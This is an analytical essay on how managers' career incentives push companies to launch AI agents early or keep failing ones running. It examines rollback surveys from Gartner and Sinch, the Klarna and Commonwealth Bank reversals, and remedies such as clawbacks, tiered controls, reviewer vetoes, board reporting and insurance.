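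Even where escalation occurs, it may have little to do with careers. The students in Staw's experiment had no jobs to protect, and an owner who chose a bad agent may want to justify the choice to herself as much as any employee does. Career pressure leads to escalation only if the people judging a manager think better of those who persist.

There is good evidence for such an audience. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, asked people to judge a chief executive who learned, with a product 90% developed, that a competitor had launched a better one. Those who read that he finished the product anyway rated his integrity and goodwill higher than did those who read that he stopped. In a second experiment, people entrusted 29% more money to someone who had chosen to continue. The difference in perceived ability was smaller and might have been due to chance.

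There is weaker evidence that people persist in order to earn this trust. In a third experiment with 1,589 participants, Dorison and colleagues found that people were about equally likely to continue whether or not anyone could see their choice. *Behavioral Evidence for Waste-Free, Personal and Interpersonal, Sunk Cost Effects* reports that people persisted more when they thought a partner could see them, but the researchers had not predicted this. Observers reward persistence, but it is still unclear whether managers continue failing projects for that reason.

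### Waiting for an excuse to stop

Managers may have a stronger reason to persist when ending a project would reveal that it was bad. *Investment busts, reputation, and the temptation to blend in with the crowd* (Grenadier, Malenko and Strebulaev, 2014) models an industry in which managers choose when to end their projects and others judge the managers' ability by the timing. Able managers tend to have better projects, so a manager who ends hers early looks less able. In the model, managers therefore keep bad projects going too long.

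This changes when an event forces some managers to end their projects, whether or not the projects are working. Suppose 100 retailers each have an AI agent that handles refunds, and half of the agents' managers are able. Twenty-five of the agents are failing, five under able managers and twenty under the others. If a manager withdraws her agent in an ordinary month, employers assume it was failing and put the chance that she is able at 20%.

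Suppose a supplier stops supporting an AI model, and twenty retailers have to withdraw their agents, however well they worked. Outsiders cannot see which withdrawals were forced. The first manager who uses this as cover to withdraw a failing agent will look about 49% likely to be able, so her reputation barely suffers. If all twenty managers who still have failing agents do the same, there will be 40 withdrawals and the figure will fall to 35%, still much better than 20%. How many do so depends on how much trouble the failing agents are causing them.

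The prospect of such an event gives managers a further reason to wait, so the industry accumulates what Grenadier and colleagues call "living dead" projects. A very small shock can then lead managers to end many of them. In rollback figures, a wave of withdrawals after a supplier's decision or a new law may therefore consist largely of agents that had been failing for months. Agents seem especially exposed to such shocks because many depend on the same few AI models.

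More surprisingly, the possibility of a moderately bad shock often leaves managers in the model better off, presumably because it gives them a less damaging way to abandon bad projects.

When managers are slow to end a harmful deployment, they weaken one of the best arguments for launching early, which is that the company can learn from use. In Gans's example, a planner learns about harm by using a risky technology. If she would stop a harmful technology only half the time, the whole expected gain disappears. A company should count on learning from an early launch only if somebody is willing to end it, and the person who approved it may be the least willing.

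### How rank and timing change the pressure

The direction of career pressure depends on who is deciding and how common agents are in the industry. The entries below are what the theories and surveys suggest, not measured effects:

| Decision-maker | Few competitors use agents | Most competitors use agents | The company's own agent is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Faster if the board or investors want AI; slower if they punish unusual failures | Faster | Prolongs it, especially after a public promise |
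| Head of customer service | Slower, unless a bonus depends on the launch or her job is already at risk | Faster, unless she fears losing her team | Prolongs it if she approved the launch |
| Security and legal staff | Slower | Slower, but with less fear of being the only ones to blame | Favours ending it |

Within the same company, career pressure can push the chief executive towards launching an AI agent while giving the head of customer service and the security staff reasons to delay it. When the agent launches depends largely on which of them can overrule the others.

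Researchers could use changes of manager to test whether the people who approved failing agents are keeping them in use. If they are, withdrawals should become more common soon after a successor arrives, because she did not choose the agent and can blame her predecessor for it. Researchers would need to exclude cases where the company replaced the manager because of the agent's problems, and compare the rest with similar companies where the manager stayed. A rise in withdrawals would not show whether the earlier managers were protecting their careers or justifying their own choices, since a successor has neither reason to keep the agent.

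## What cancellations and rollbacks show

If career pressure makes companies launch AI agents too early, we should expect them to have to withdraw some of those agents later. Several forecasts and surveys that seem to measure this count different events. A cancellation ends an agent project, even one that never got beyond testing, whereas a rollback withdraws a deployed agent or reduces what it may do.

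### Two forecasts of 40%

In a widely quoted forecast from June 2025, the research and advisory firm Gartner (2025) said that companies would cancel over 40% of their AI agent projects by the end of 2027 because of escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner did not break the figure down by reason, so it does not show how many cancellations would be due to inadequate controls.

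Gartner's analyst Anushree Verma described most of the projects as early experiments driven by hype. She warned that hype could hide the real cost of agents and stop projects from reaching live use, so many of the cancellations she expected would come before deployment. Some of the projects may not involve agents. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of suppliers claiming to sell agents really did, while many others had renamed older products such as chatbots.

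Gartner published the forecast together with a January 2025 poll of 3,412 webinar attendees, which makes the forecast look better supported than it is. In the poll, 19% of respondents said their organisation had invested significantly in agents, 42% said it had invested conservatively and 8% said it had invested nothing. The other 31% were waiting or unsure. These answers contain no information about cancellations, and webinar attendees are not a representative sample of companies.

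In May 2026, Gartner (2026) made a second forecast, also with a figure of 40%. It predicted that by 2027, 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents because of governance gaps they discover only after incidents in live use. Demoting an agent means giving it less freedom. For example, the retailer would demote its refund agent by requiring an employee to approve every payment.

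Either forecast could easily come true without the other. Suppose 100 companies each have ten agent projects. If every company cancels four of them in testing, 40% of projects end but no company has demoted a live agent. If instead 40 companies each demote one agent after an incident, the second forecast comes true even though only 4% of the agents were demoted.

The second forecast is more relevant to premature deployment because it concerns live agents whose controls turn out to be inadequate. But Gartner blames uniform controls rather than haste. It argues that applying the same controls to every agent holds back the simple ones and leaves the more autonomous ones too free, a mistake a company could make even after a year of careful preparation.

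It is also unclear whether the 40% refers to all enterprises or only to those that already have fully autonomous agents. The forecast is much bolder if it covers all enterprises, because such agents would have to spread very quickly before 40% could demote one. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) reported that just 15% of the managers in charge of business software were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents.

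Gartner does not seem to have revised its first forecast or published a count of cancellations to test it. DIGITAL X's *エージェント型AIプロジェクトは2027年末までに4割が中止、ガートナーが説く回避策* (2026), a Japanese report on a Gartner event in August 2026, repeats the forecast that over 40% of agentic AI projects will be cancelled by the end of 2027.

### Counts that disagree

In November 2026, SnapLogic's *New Research Reveals 54% of Enterprises Have Abandoned Agentic AI Projects* (2026) attributed the abandonments to unclear business value. This later survey does not establish that the first forecast has already come true, because it counted enterprises rather than projects. A company with twenty projects would be included if it had abandoned only one. If each of the 54% had abandoned one project in ten, companies would have cancelled only about 5% of all projects.

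*AI Rollback* (2026), a story from the Indian news agency ANI, reports a much lower figure from another survey of organisations, by CambrianEdge.ai. The survey found that 18% had abandoned or rolled back AI initiatives after quality failures and trouble getting people to use them. It also found that 62% had no defined process for reviewing work produced by AI, so some of the organisations that had not abandoned or rolled back initiatives may have had quality failures that nobody noticed.

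Two surveys that counted individual uses or projects are easier to reconcile. Gartner (2026) asked 782 leaders of IT infrastructure and operations about their uses of AI in late 2025. Only 28% of those uses fully succeeded and met expectations for financial return, while 20% failed outright. In Jitterbit's *‘AI Accountability’ tops list of enterprise requirements for new AI tools* (2026), companies said that 78% of their AI projects delivered real business value. Both results leave roughly a fifth of the work as failures, since the half of Gartner's cases that neither failed nor fully succeeded could count as delivering some value. Both surveys covered AI in general, so neither gives a failure rate for agents.

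### The 74% of companies that withdrew an agent

The most detailed count of rollbacks comes from Sinch, which sells the infrastructure companies use to message and call customers. According to *About “The AI Production Paradox” research* (2026), the company's January 2026 survey covered 2,527 directors and executives responsible for AI in customer communications, all at organisations with at least 1,000 employees. Sinch excluded organisations with no plans to use AI for this purpose.

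Sinch's *The AI Production Paradox* (2026) reports that 62% of the organisations surveyed had AI agents in live use with customers. Of these, 74% had shut down or rolled back at least one agent. That is about 1,160 organisations, or 46% of the full sample.

The wording of the question makes a high figure likely. Respondents to the survey in Sinch's *Production is where the real story starts* (2026) were asked whether a deployed agent had "ever" been rolled back or shut down because of a governance failure, so an afternoon's pause counts as much as a permanent withdrawal. The average company used AI on 3.3 channels, such as email and web chat. If a company had one agent on each of three channels, and each agent independently had a 35% chance of ever being rolled back, the chance of at least one rollback would be 73%.

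Respondents who reported a rollback also chose a cause. Of all the companies with live agents that answered, including those with no rollbacks, 31% blamed a rollback on leaked customer data, 22% on false statements or risks to the brand, 16% on being unable to work out what had gone wrong, and 4% on another governance problem. Among only the companies that had rolled back an agent, about 42% blamed leaked data and 22% blamed being unable to trace what had happened.

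The last of these causes is the clearest evidence of a missing control, because it means the log was missing or inadequate. A data leak is weaker evidence, because an agent can leak data despite sensible access limits. Sinch did not ask which controls companies had at launch, or whether anyone knew that one was unfinished. The survey therefore gives some support to the link between missing controls and withdrawal, but it does not connect either to career pressure.

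Sinch has an interest in the result because it sells communications infrastructure, which it concludes is the underlying problem. It also reports that 91% of companies with a rollback have considered or are considering a new provider. Its main evidence is a correlation of 0.52 between satisfaction with infrastructure and confidence in deploying AI. *Infrastructure is where the race gets decided* (Sinch, 2026) therefore calls satisfaction the best predictor of "deployment success". But confidence is a poor measure of success, since 75% of the confident respondents had rolled back an agent, almost the same share as in the whole sample. An independent panel recruited the respondents, which makes the rollback count more believable than Sinch's explanation of it.

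### Why companies with mature controls report more rollbacks

Among companies that called their guardrails "fully mature", 81% had rolled back an agent, compared with 74% of all companies, which might suggest that controls don't help. Because the average includes the companies with mature guardrails, the gap between them and the rest is somewhat larger than seven points. If they made up a quarter of all companies, the rate among the rest would be about 72%.

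Sinch's explanation is that companies with better monitoring notice failures that others miss. A fairly small advantage in detection would be enough to explain the difference in rollback rates. Suppose 90% of companies in each group have had a serious failure, and that companies withdraw an agent whenever they notice a failure. If those with mature guardrails notice 90% of failures and the others notice 80%, the rollback rates will be 81% and 72%. If this explanation is right, the true failure rate is higher than the rollback rate, and some agents that should be offline are still talking to customers.

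Some business leaders may not hear about rollbacks. In Sinch's *The visibility gap that’s dividing leaders* (2026), 78% of technical leaders reported a rollback, compared with 69% of business leaders. These figures don't include failures that monitoring missed, because those would not have led to a rollback.

Sinch's product chief, Daniel Morris, draws two conflicting conclusions from the 81% figure. In ITPro's *AI agents aren't cutting it in customer service*, he says that mature teams would have fewer rollbacks if governance were the solution, and also that higher rollback rates reflect better monitoring. If better monitoring explains the higher rate, that rate can't be evidence that governance doesn't work.

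More ambitious deployment could produce the same gap. In the example with three agents, the chance of at least one rollback was 73%. With a fourth agent, it would be 82%, even though no single agent was riskier. Companies with mature guardrails seem to be more ambitious, at least in some industries. In retail, the companies with the most mature guardrails had the highest deployment rates. In financial services, each step up in guardrail maturity doubled the odds that a company was at the most advanced level of deployment.

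Regional figures show that the amount of deployment doesn't fully explain how often organisations roll agents back. In Sinch's North American edition, 64% of organisations had agents in live use, and 63% of those had rolled one back. In the Latin American edition, 63% had live agents, but 82% of those had rolled one back. The regions may differ in privacy law, the tasks companies give to agents and how willing executives are to admit a failure. Regional averages also give little evidence of whether the most ambitious companies in a region have the most rollbacks.

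Another possible explanation, which Sinch does not discuss, is that companies build better guardrails after a failure such as a leak of customer data. The survey asked about guardrails in January 2026 but about rollbacks at any time, so the failures may have come first. Sinch's *Investing in trust isn't enough* (2026) found that 38% of engineering teams with live agents spent most of their time on guardrails, compared with 29% of teams that had not launched. Some companies may therefore be building their controls after launch, as the theory of premature deployment would predict. But live agents also need ongoing maintenance, which could explain the difference.

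The maturity ratings are doubtful. In healthcare, 36% of top executives called their guardrails fully mature, but only 18% of the directors and managers below them did. A company can be rated "mature" because an executive doesn't know that its logging is unfinished.

The 81% is therefore poor evidence against controls. Sinch could learn more from its data by comparing companies that have used the same number of agents for the same length of time. It would also need to ask when each company finished its guardrails. If companies that had guardrails before launch still had more rollbacks, but smaller incidents, the likely reason would be better detection.

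### Two companies with the same cancellation rate

Even an accurate count of cancelled projects would not show how many launches were premature. Suppose two companies each have 100 ideas for agents. Both know from experience that about 40 will turn out badly, but not which ones. A good agent is worth $300,000, while a bad one causes $500,000 of damage if it goes live before anyone finds the fault.

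The first company pilots every agent. Each pilot costs $40,000, including the savings lost while it runs, and the company cancels the 40 bad agents before launch. The second company launches all 100 at once without controls and withdraws the 40 bad ones after they have caused damage.

| | Company that runs pilots | Company that launches at once |
|---|---|---|
| Projects ended | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
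| Cost of pilots | $4 million | $0 |
| Damage from bad agents | $0 | $20 million |
| Value of good agents | $18 million | $18 million |
| Total | +$14 million | −$2 million |

Both companies have a cancellation rate of 40%, but only the second launched agents prematurely. A pilot would have cost it $40,000 and avoided an expected loss of $200,000 per agent, so all its launches were premature given what it knew at the time, including the 60 that went well.

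A third company might launch all 100 agents without keeping a log and never find out which ones are bad. Its cancellation rate would be zero, but its result would be the worst of the three. The rate can also be low because managers delay ending failing projects to protect their reputations. A cancellation rate, whether low or high, is therefore not enough on its own to justify reassurance or alarm.

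Executives seem to plan for many of their projects to fail. *From Pilot to Profit*, published by the data platform vendor Snowflake, reports that executives expect about 41% of the agent projects they sponsor to fail over three years. This is almost the same as the figure in Gartner's first forecast, but Snowflake presents abandoned pilots as a normal part of experimenting to find the projects that work.

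Greg Carlucci, an analyst at Gartner, takes a similar view. He told CX Dive that rollbacks are almost a positive sign, because some problems appear only when real customers use an agent. Gans's model of learning from use partly supports this view, but a data leak is a harmful way to learn that an agent had too much access. Rollbacks don't seem to have discouraged companies. ITPro reports that 98% of Sinch's respondents planned to increase their investment in AI.

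Researchers would need records of individual launches, including those of agents still running, to distinguish careful companies from hasty ones. The most important record is a list of the controls that worked on launch day. Without it, nobody can tell whether an agent failed because a control was missing or failed with every control in place.

Researchers would also need to know how serious each incident was, because severity can indicate how well the company monitored its agent. A retailer that withdraws its agent after three wrong refunds of $60 has a working log and someone who reads it, while one that withdraws it after a $5 million fraud probably had neither. The time between the first error and the withdrawal helps for the same reason. The time since launch is less useful, because an agent withdrawn within a week might have had excellent monitoring or a fault that one day of testing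 would have found.

Cancellations and rollbacks can't identify career pressure as a cause without a record of who approved each launch and what that person stood to gain. Career pressure would be a likely cause if managers with a launch bonus approved agents with fewer working controls than owners or managers without a bonus did at similar companies, and if those agents later caused more serious incidents.

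### Klarna

Two well-known reversals, at Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, show how much of this information is usually missing. Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month. Klarna estimated that this was two-thirds of its customer service chats and equal to the work of 700 full-time staff. The assistant handled refunds and returns as well as questions.

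In May 2025, Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people to work remotely in customer service and promised that customers would always be able to reach a human.

Klarna kept its AI assistant while hiring people, though many reports presented the hiring as the failure of its AI. In November 2025, the company said the assistant was doing the work of 853 full-time staff, more than at the start. Hiring people alongside an agent counts as a rollback only if the company also withdraws the agent or reduces what it may do, and Klarna announced neither.

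It is also doubtful that the launch was premature. Klarna expected the assistant to add $40 million to its profit in 2024, and Siemiatkowski criticized the quality of service, not fraud, leaked data or a missing control. The company's mistake may have been to rely too much on a useful agent, which it could also have done after a later launch.

Career pressure in the usual sense applies less to Siemiatkowski than to most chief executives, because he co-founded Klarna and owned a substantial share of it, so he bore part of the cost of any mistake. But he had a reason to publicise savings from AI, because Klarna was preparing to sell shares to the public and listed in New York in September 2025. Li found that companies talk more about AI around share offerings, when investors reward it most. However, a higher share price would also have benefited Klarna's other owners. No public record shows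 who chose the launch date or whether anyone advised waiting, so the four-part test for blaming career pressure can't be met.

### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

In July 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to answer calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were increasing, and that the bank was offering staff overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

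The bank reversed the cuts in August and apologised. It admitted that it had not properly considered everything relevant to the decision and that the 45 roles were still needed. The employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles or leave.

Even the bank's figure was a weak reason for the cuts. Spread over 45 people, 2,000 calls a week is about nine calls each per working day, which seems a light load for someone whose job is answering phones. The bank may have had other evidence, but it published none that would settle whether the cuts were justified.

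The bank reversed the job cuts, and there is no public sign that it withdrew the bot. So the evidence points to premature cuts rather than a premature deployment. But switching off an agent returns its work to people. In Sinch's survey, 35% of respondents said the main effect of a failed agent was extra work for human support staff. If those staff have been cut, a manager has a reason to leave a faulty agent running.

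Gartner (2026) surveyed 350 executives at companies with at least $1 billion in revenue that were piloting or using AI agents or other autonomous technology. About 80% reported cutting jobs, and the share was nearly the same whether their returns were high or poor, so job cuts are weak evidence that the technology works. A manager who reports 45 fewer salaries can look successful before anyone knows whether the bot can do the work.

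That would give an ambitious manager a reason to announce cuts early, but there is no public evidence that this happened at the bank. The bank has not said who proposed the cuts or whether anyone's bonus depended on them. A wrong forecast of the number of calls would explain the episode just as well.

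## Changing what managers are rewarded for

A company that suspects its managers of launching AI agents too early can change what they gain from a launch or give part of the decision to someone else. Nobody appears to have tested these remedies on managers who approve agents, so much of the evidence comes from banks. Loan officers face a similar temptation, because a bank can count approved loans immediately but learns only later which borrowers default.

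### Bonuses without a deadline

The simplest remedy is to stop paying managers for launching by a particular date. If the several-tasks model is right, they would then have less reason to neglect the log and the access limits. *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* (Agarwal and Ben-David, 2014) describes a bank that made the opposite change, moving loan officers from a fixed salary to pay based on loan volume. The loan origination rate rose by 31%, the size of loans by 15%, and the default rate by 28%.

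Deadlines can do harm even when no bonus depends on them. Cohen, Gurun and Li (2020) found in *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* that drug regulators in the United States, Europe and Asia issued 18.6% of their approvals in December, more than double the average for any other month. Approvals also surged before Thanksgiving in the United States but not in Asia, and before Lunar New Year in Asia but not in the United States. Drugs approved just before these dates later had more reported side effects, including more deaths. Cohen and colleagues found no sign that the December drugs were more complex, and they know of no country that formally judges its regulators on their output for the calendar year. They suggest that regulators lean towards approval because everyone sees an approval immediately, while its harms may take years to appear.

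A retailer that ends its launch bonus but keeps celebrating launches every quarter may still have some rushed launches. Cohen and colleagues propose a "holding tank", in which some drugs approved in busy periods get a second review before the final go-ahead. The retailer could do the same with agents approved in the last two weeks of a quarter.

Removing the bonus can backfire, because a manager with nothing to gain from a launch may hold back an agent that would benefit her company. The company would do better to keep a reward and pay it for a sound launch, no matter when it happens.

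### Repaying the bonus after an incident

The company could also use a clawback, which requires a manager to repay a bonus if something goes wrong. Suppose a manager gets $50,000 for launching an agent and must repay it if a serious incident follows within six months. The controls will take six more months to finish, and until then the risk of an incident is 4% a month. He has a 78% chance of keeping the money, so launching now is worth about $39,000 to him, and he will still do it if a later launch earns him nothing.

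If a launch with controls in month six earns the same bonus on the same terms, and the risk is then 0.5% a month, waiting is worth about $48,500. He waits. This assumes that he values money in six months as much as money today and that the launch affects his career in no other way. It also assumes that he trusts the offer and expects any serious incident to come to light. The table shows what happens when either of those last two assumptions fails:

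| What the manager expects | Value of launching now | Value of launching in month six |
|---|---|---|
| A later launch earns nothing | $39,100 | $0 |
| A later launch earns the same bonus | $39,100 | $48,500 |
| There is a 20% chance that the company will have dropped the offer by then | $39,100 | $38,800 |
| The offer is safe, but without a log only one serious incident in ten comes to light in time | $48,800 | $48,500 |

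A manager who expects a new boss or a reorganisation has good reason to doubt the offer. The clawback also gives him a reason to run the agent without a log, because he repays nothing for an incident that nobody discovers. Extending the repayment period to a year would hardly change his decision, since an agent launched now would have its controls in place for the second half of that year.

Clawbacks, too, can make managers delay launches that would benefit the company. If an incident would cost the company $2 million instead of $5 million, the company would gain $120,000 by launching now, but the manager would still wait because waiting would leave them $9,400 better off.

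*Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking* (Cole, Kanz and Klapper, 2012) tested a similar threat on experienced loan officers in India, who made more than 14,000 decisions about real loan applications. Some officers started with money they could lose by approving loans that defaulted. These officers examined applications more carefully and lent more cautiously, but their loans were only moderately more profitable.

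The experiment also delayed some officers' pay by three months. The delay reduced effort by 5% to 14% among officers who earned money for good loans and lost it for bad ones, but it also reduced the harm done by paying officers for volume. Delay seems to weaken any incentive, so it helps only if the incentive was a bad one.

Britain requires banks to delay bonuses for key risk-takers. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) reports that in 2021 the minimum delay was three to seven years, and banks could claw bonuses back for seven to ten. In the paper's model, shareholders respond to such rules by changing other parts of pay. Moderate delays in the model reliably reduce risk only when employees could get good jobs elsewhere, and very long delays always backfire.

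Hoffmann and colleagues assume that bankers take too much risk because their shareholders want them to. Their objection is weaker when a manager launches against the owners' wishes, because those owners want the clawback to work. When the company gains from an early launch and outsiders bear the harm, the objection is stronger. If the law required a clawback in the example above, the company could cancel its effect by paying the manager an extra $10,000 to launch now.

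### Controls before live access

A company can refuse to give any agent live access until certain controls work, so that managers cannot trade them for an earlier date. Gartner, which expects many companies to demote or withdraw agents, argues that the list should depend on how freely the agent can act and how much it can access. It describes four levels, which would apply to a refund agent roughly as follows:

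| Level | What the refund agent does | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Summarises an order for the employee who asked | Limited data access, user login, usage log, basic tests |
| Advise | Recommends a refund, which an employee checks and pays | The same, plus accuracy tests and training in when to trust the agent |
| Act with approval | Pays each refund after an employee approves it | Strong security tests, a record of approvals, a plan for incidents |
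| Act autonomously | Pays refunds within set limits while employees check exceptions and logs | Continuous monitoring, enforced limits, quick reversal, an automatic stop, a clear owner |

Gartner warns that heavy controls on simple agents encourage "shadow development", in which employees build agents without approval. If an agent that only summarises orders needs a six-week review, an impatient employee may connect one to the order system with her own login. The security team then can't limit the agent, because they don't know it exists. Gartner gives no figures on how often this happens.

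Lighter controls for simpler agents reduce this danger but give managers a reason to understate what an agent does. Banks have had a similar problem. *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020) examined almost 250,000 loan applications whose ratings came entirely from hard information. Loan officers paid by volume still manipulated the ratings, and weak performers did so more towards the end of the year. An earlier version, *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, found that officers repeatedly tried to get loans over the cut-off.

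A manager could classify an autonomous refund agent as one that acts with approval, then have a single employee approve 400 payments a day. The company should therefore test the controls instead of relying on the manager's classification. For example, someone outside the team could try to make the agent send $5,000 to a stranger's card.

A fixed list can also delay a launch for controls that hardly matter. In the main example, fraudsters drain $5 million from the refund account over a long weekend, or about $70,000 an hour. An automatic stop that works within an hour would cut the loss to about $70,000. The retailer would then gain about $580,000 by launching six months early, instead of losing $600,000. If the engineers can build the stop in two weeks, the retailer should launch then rather than wait six months for the other controls. These figures cover only the stolen money, so a risk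 of leaked bank details could still justify the longer wait.

Singapore's framework for AI agents also bases controls on what an agent is allowed to do. Under the framework, companies should limit agents' autonomy, decide when a human must approve an action and monitor agents throughout their use, according to PYMNTS's *Governance Helps Agentic AI Move Faster Inside Companies*.

### A reviewer with a veto

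Required controls achieve little if the launching manager can grant her own exceptions. The company could instead give a veto to a reviewer who does not report to her and earns nothing from launches.

The best evidence for this arrangement comes from *Playing the devil's advocate* (Berg, 2014), which studied about 75,000 mortgage applications at a large European bank. The bank paid loan officers for volume and paid risk managers a fixed salary. Officers could approve safer mortgages alone, but a risk manager had to approve the riskier ones.

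The riskier mortgages often had lower default rates. In one group of borrowers with similar ratings, 1.77% of those who borrowed more than the property was worth defaulted, compared with 5.26% of those who borrowed less. Loans for more than the property's value needed a risk manager's approval, while nobody reviewed the others. When the bank extended the reviews to more loans in May 2009, defaults fell sharply among those loans but not among the rest. Berg concluded that the reviews cut defaults by more than half, even after allowing for officers who altered applications to avoid review.

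The bank blamed risk managers for excessive defaults, but default rates do not count the good loans a reviewer refuses, so the managers had a reason to refuse too many. An understanding that they would approve a certain share of applications limited this, and they approved about 80% of those they saw. An expected approval rate would be harder to apply to AI agents. If a company reviews six agents a year, a single refusal changes the rate by 17 percentage points. The company could instead require reviewers to name the missing control and what would count as fixing it, so that others can challenge an unreasonable refusal.

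Berg also cites experiments in which people put in less effort when they felt controlled. Engineers who expect a reviewer to find every fault may likewise test less carefully.

### Forecasts written before rivals move

A manager can hide bad results from her own tests by copying a rival's launch. To prevent this kind of reputational herding, the company could have her write down, before she knows what rivals have decided, whether an early launch is likely to pay off.

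In the earlier example of two retailers, suppose employers take the manager's forecast at face value and eventually learn whether launching was right. If she has bad test results and reports them honestly, employers will put the chance that she is able at 0.50 on average. If she reports good results instead, the average falls to 0.36, because her real results are her best guide both to the outcome and to what an able rival will find. Once she has filed an honest forecast, she can no longer hide anything by copying the rival's launch.

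This stops working when opinion is very one-sided. With the same numbers, if everyone already thinks there is more than a 70% chance that launching is right, the manager does better to predict success whatever her tests show. So forecasts may fail when enthusiasm for AI is greatest.

No study appears to have tested this remedy on managers, and the nearest evidence is discouraging. Cole and colleagues found that loan officers paid for volume gave loans ratings up to 0.3 standard deviations too favourable, although the ratings did not affect their pay. They suggest the officers disliked thinking they were approving bad loans, and so came to believe the loans were better. A manager with a launch bonus might deceive herself in the same way, so the company should also get a forecast from someone with no bonus at stake.

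### Credit for stopping

Managers who are slow to end failing projects may need a reason to admit failure. Berg describes a study of loan officers who were reluctant to report bad news about borrowers they had handled for years, because the news would reflect poorly on their own judgement. Rotating the officers helped. A company could similarly ask someone other than the manager who launched an agent to decide each quarter whether to keep using it.

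A clawback can make the problem worse if withdrawing an agent also triggers repayment. Suppose the manager with the $50,000 bonus learns that his agent now has a 10% monthly chance of a serious incident, and three months of the repayment period remain. He would repay $13,550 on average if he left it running, but $50,000 if he withdrew it.

If the manager could keep his bonus after any withdrawal, he could launch an unfinished agent, collect the money and withdraw the agent a week later. To prevent this, the company could agree before the launch on the conditions for stopping, such as more than 5% wrong refunds in the daily samples. He would keep the bonus if the launch had met the required controls and he stopped when those conditions were met. Credit for stopping should also depend on the evidence he recorded, because a flat reward for every cancelled project would encourage managers to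 start hopeless ones. Boards may find it difficult to reward stopping, since people tend to trust a leader who persists.

### What the board hears

A board that hears only about launches will tend to reward launches. Managers could also report every serious incident, rollback and exception to the required controls. This would reveal skipped work, but judging managers by simple counts would penalize those who monitor their agents well, so the reports should also give each incident's cost and how quickly staff caught it. The law professor Pierluigi Matera warns in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) that a fall in alerts from an AI monitoring system may be as worrying as a rise in detected risks.

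Boeing's experience shows the limits of such reports. After two crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, shareholders sued the directors, and the settlement created a board committee on safety. The committee met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Its reporting system was meant to tell directors about significant incidents within 24 hours or as soon as practicable. In January 2024, a panel filling an unused door opening still blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet.

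Boeing shareholders sued again, and the Delaware judge Morgan Zurn dismissed the case in August 2026. Delaware law matters because many large American companies are incorporated there. Zurn (2026) explains in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* that directors breach their duty of oversight only if they act in bad faith, which requires more than gross negligence. Directors act in bad faith if they fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they consciously fail to monitor the one they have.

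The shareholders had treated nearly every report about manufacturing risks as a warning that the board ignored. Zurn objected that this risked turning thorough reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". Directors therefore have little reason to avoid reports about AI agents for fear of having them used against them, but they do have to respond to serious warnings. Akin Gump's *Delaware Court of Chancery Rules Workplace Sexual Misconduct Oversight Failures Can Support* (2026) describes a ruling that directors and senior officers may be liable for failing to respond in good faith to clear signs of sexual misconduct.

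The duty does little to prevent premature launches. Zurn distinguishes legal risks from business risks and cites an earlier ruling that how much a company does to prevent crimes against itself is a business decision, unless the law requires more. Directors would almost never be liable for a refund agent that exposes only the retailer's own money to fraud, but they could be liable for one that leaks customer data if they knew it was breaking privacy law and did nothing.

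Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis reported in *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (May 2026) that no Delaware court had yet decided an oversight claim about AI risk. Matera expects the legal standard to stay the same, but expects records such as board minutes and tests of the AI system to matter more. The law firm Wachtell Lipton (2026) likewise advises that a documented good-faith effort protects directors. This gives boards a reason to collect reports, but not necessarily to act on less obvious warnings.

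Claims of this kind rarely reach trial. The first trial, over a fatal listeria outbreak linked to the ice cream maker Blue Bell, ended in March 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial*, 2026). Insurers have paid for settlements at many other companies (Bloomberg Law, *Why Blue Bell Went to Trial Without D&O Coverage*, 2026). Officers also have this duty within their own areas, but the head of a refund desk may not be senior enough to count as an officer.

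### Liability and insurance

Liability to customers could do more than directors' duties to prevent launches that are good for the company but bad for society. In the earlier example, an incident costs the company $2 million and outsiders $3 million, and launching early gains the company $120,000. If the company were legally required to compensate outsiders in full, it would lose $600,000 by launching early.

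The manager with a launch bonus would still expect to gain $13,000, so the company would also have to change her pay, but it would now have a reason to do so. Similarly, Hoffmann and colleagues prefer rules that make bank shareholders bear more of the losses, because shareholders would then write more careful pay contracts themselves.

Insurance can weaken this effect. Suppose an insurer covers $4 million of a $5 million incident and charges $20,000 a month, as if the controls were already in place. The company then gains $240,000 by launching six months early, when it would have lost $600,000 without insurance, and the insurer covers the difference. If the insurer checks the controls and charges $160,000 a month until they are ready, the company again loses $600,000 by launching early. An insurer could therefore act as an outside reviewer by inspecting agents, but it would encourage premature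 launches if it only asked for a signed form.

*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market in which a language model made decisions for 300 imaginary firms over 300 days. Averaged over three pairs of runs, 84% of the firms used AI at the end when insurance was available, and 75% when it was not. The average number of bankruptcies was 1.33 with insurance and 4.33 without it.

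These results show how a language model behaved under rules the researchers wrote, and they are not evidence about real firms. The simulation also held moral hazard constant, so firms could not become more careless once insured. It therefore can't show whether insurance would lead companies to launch agents before their controls were ready.
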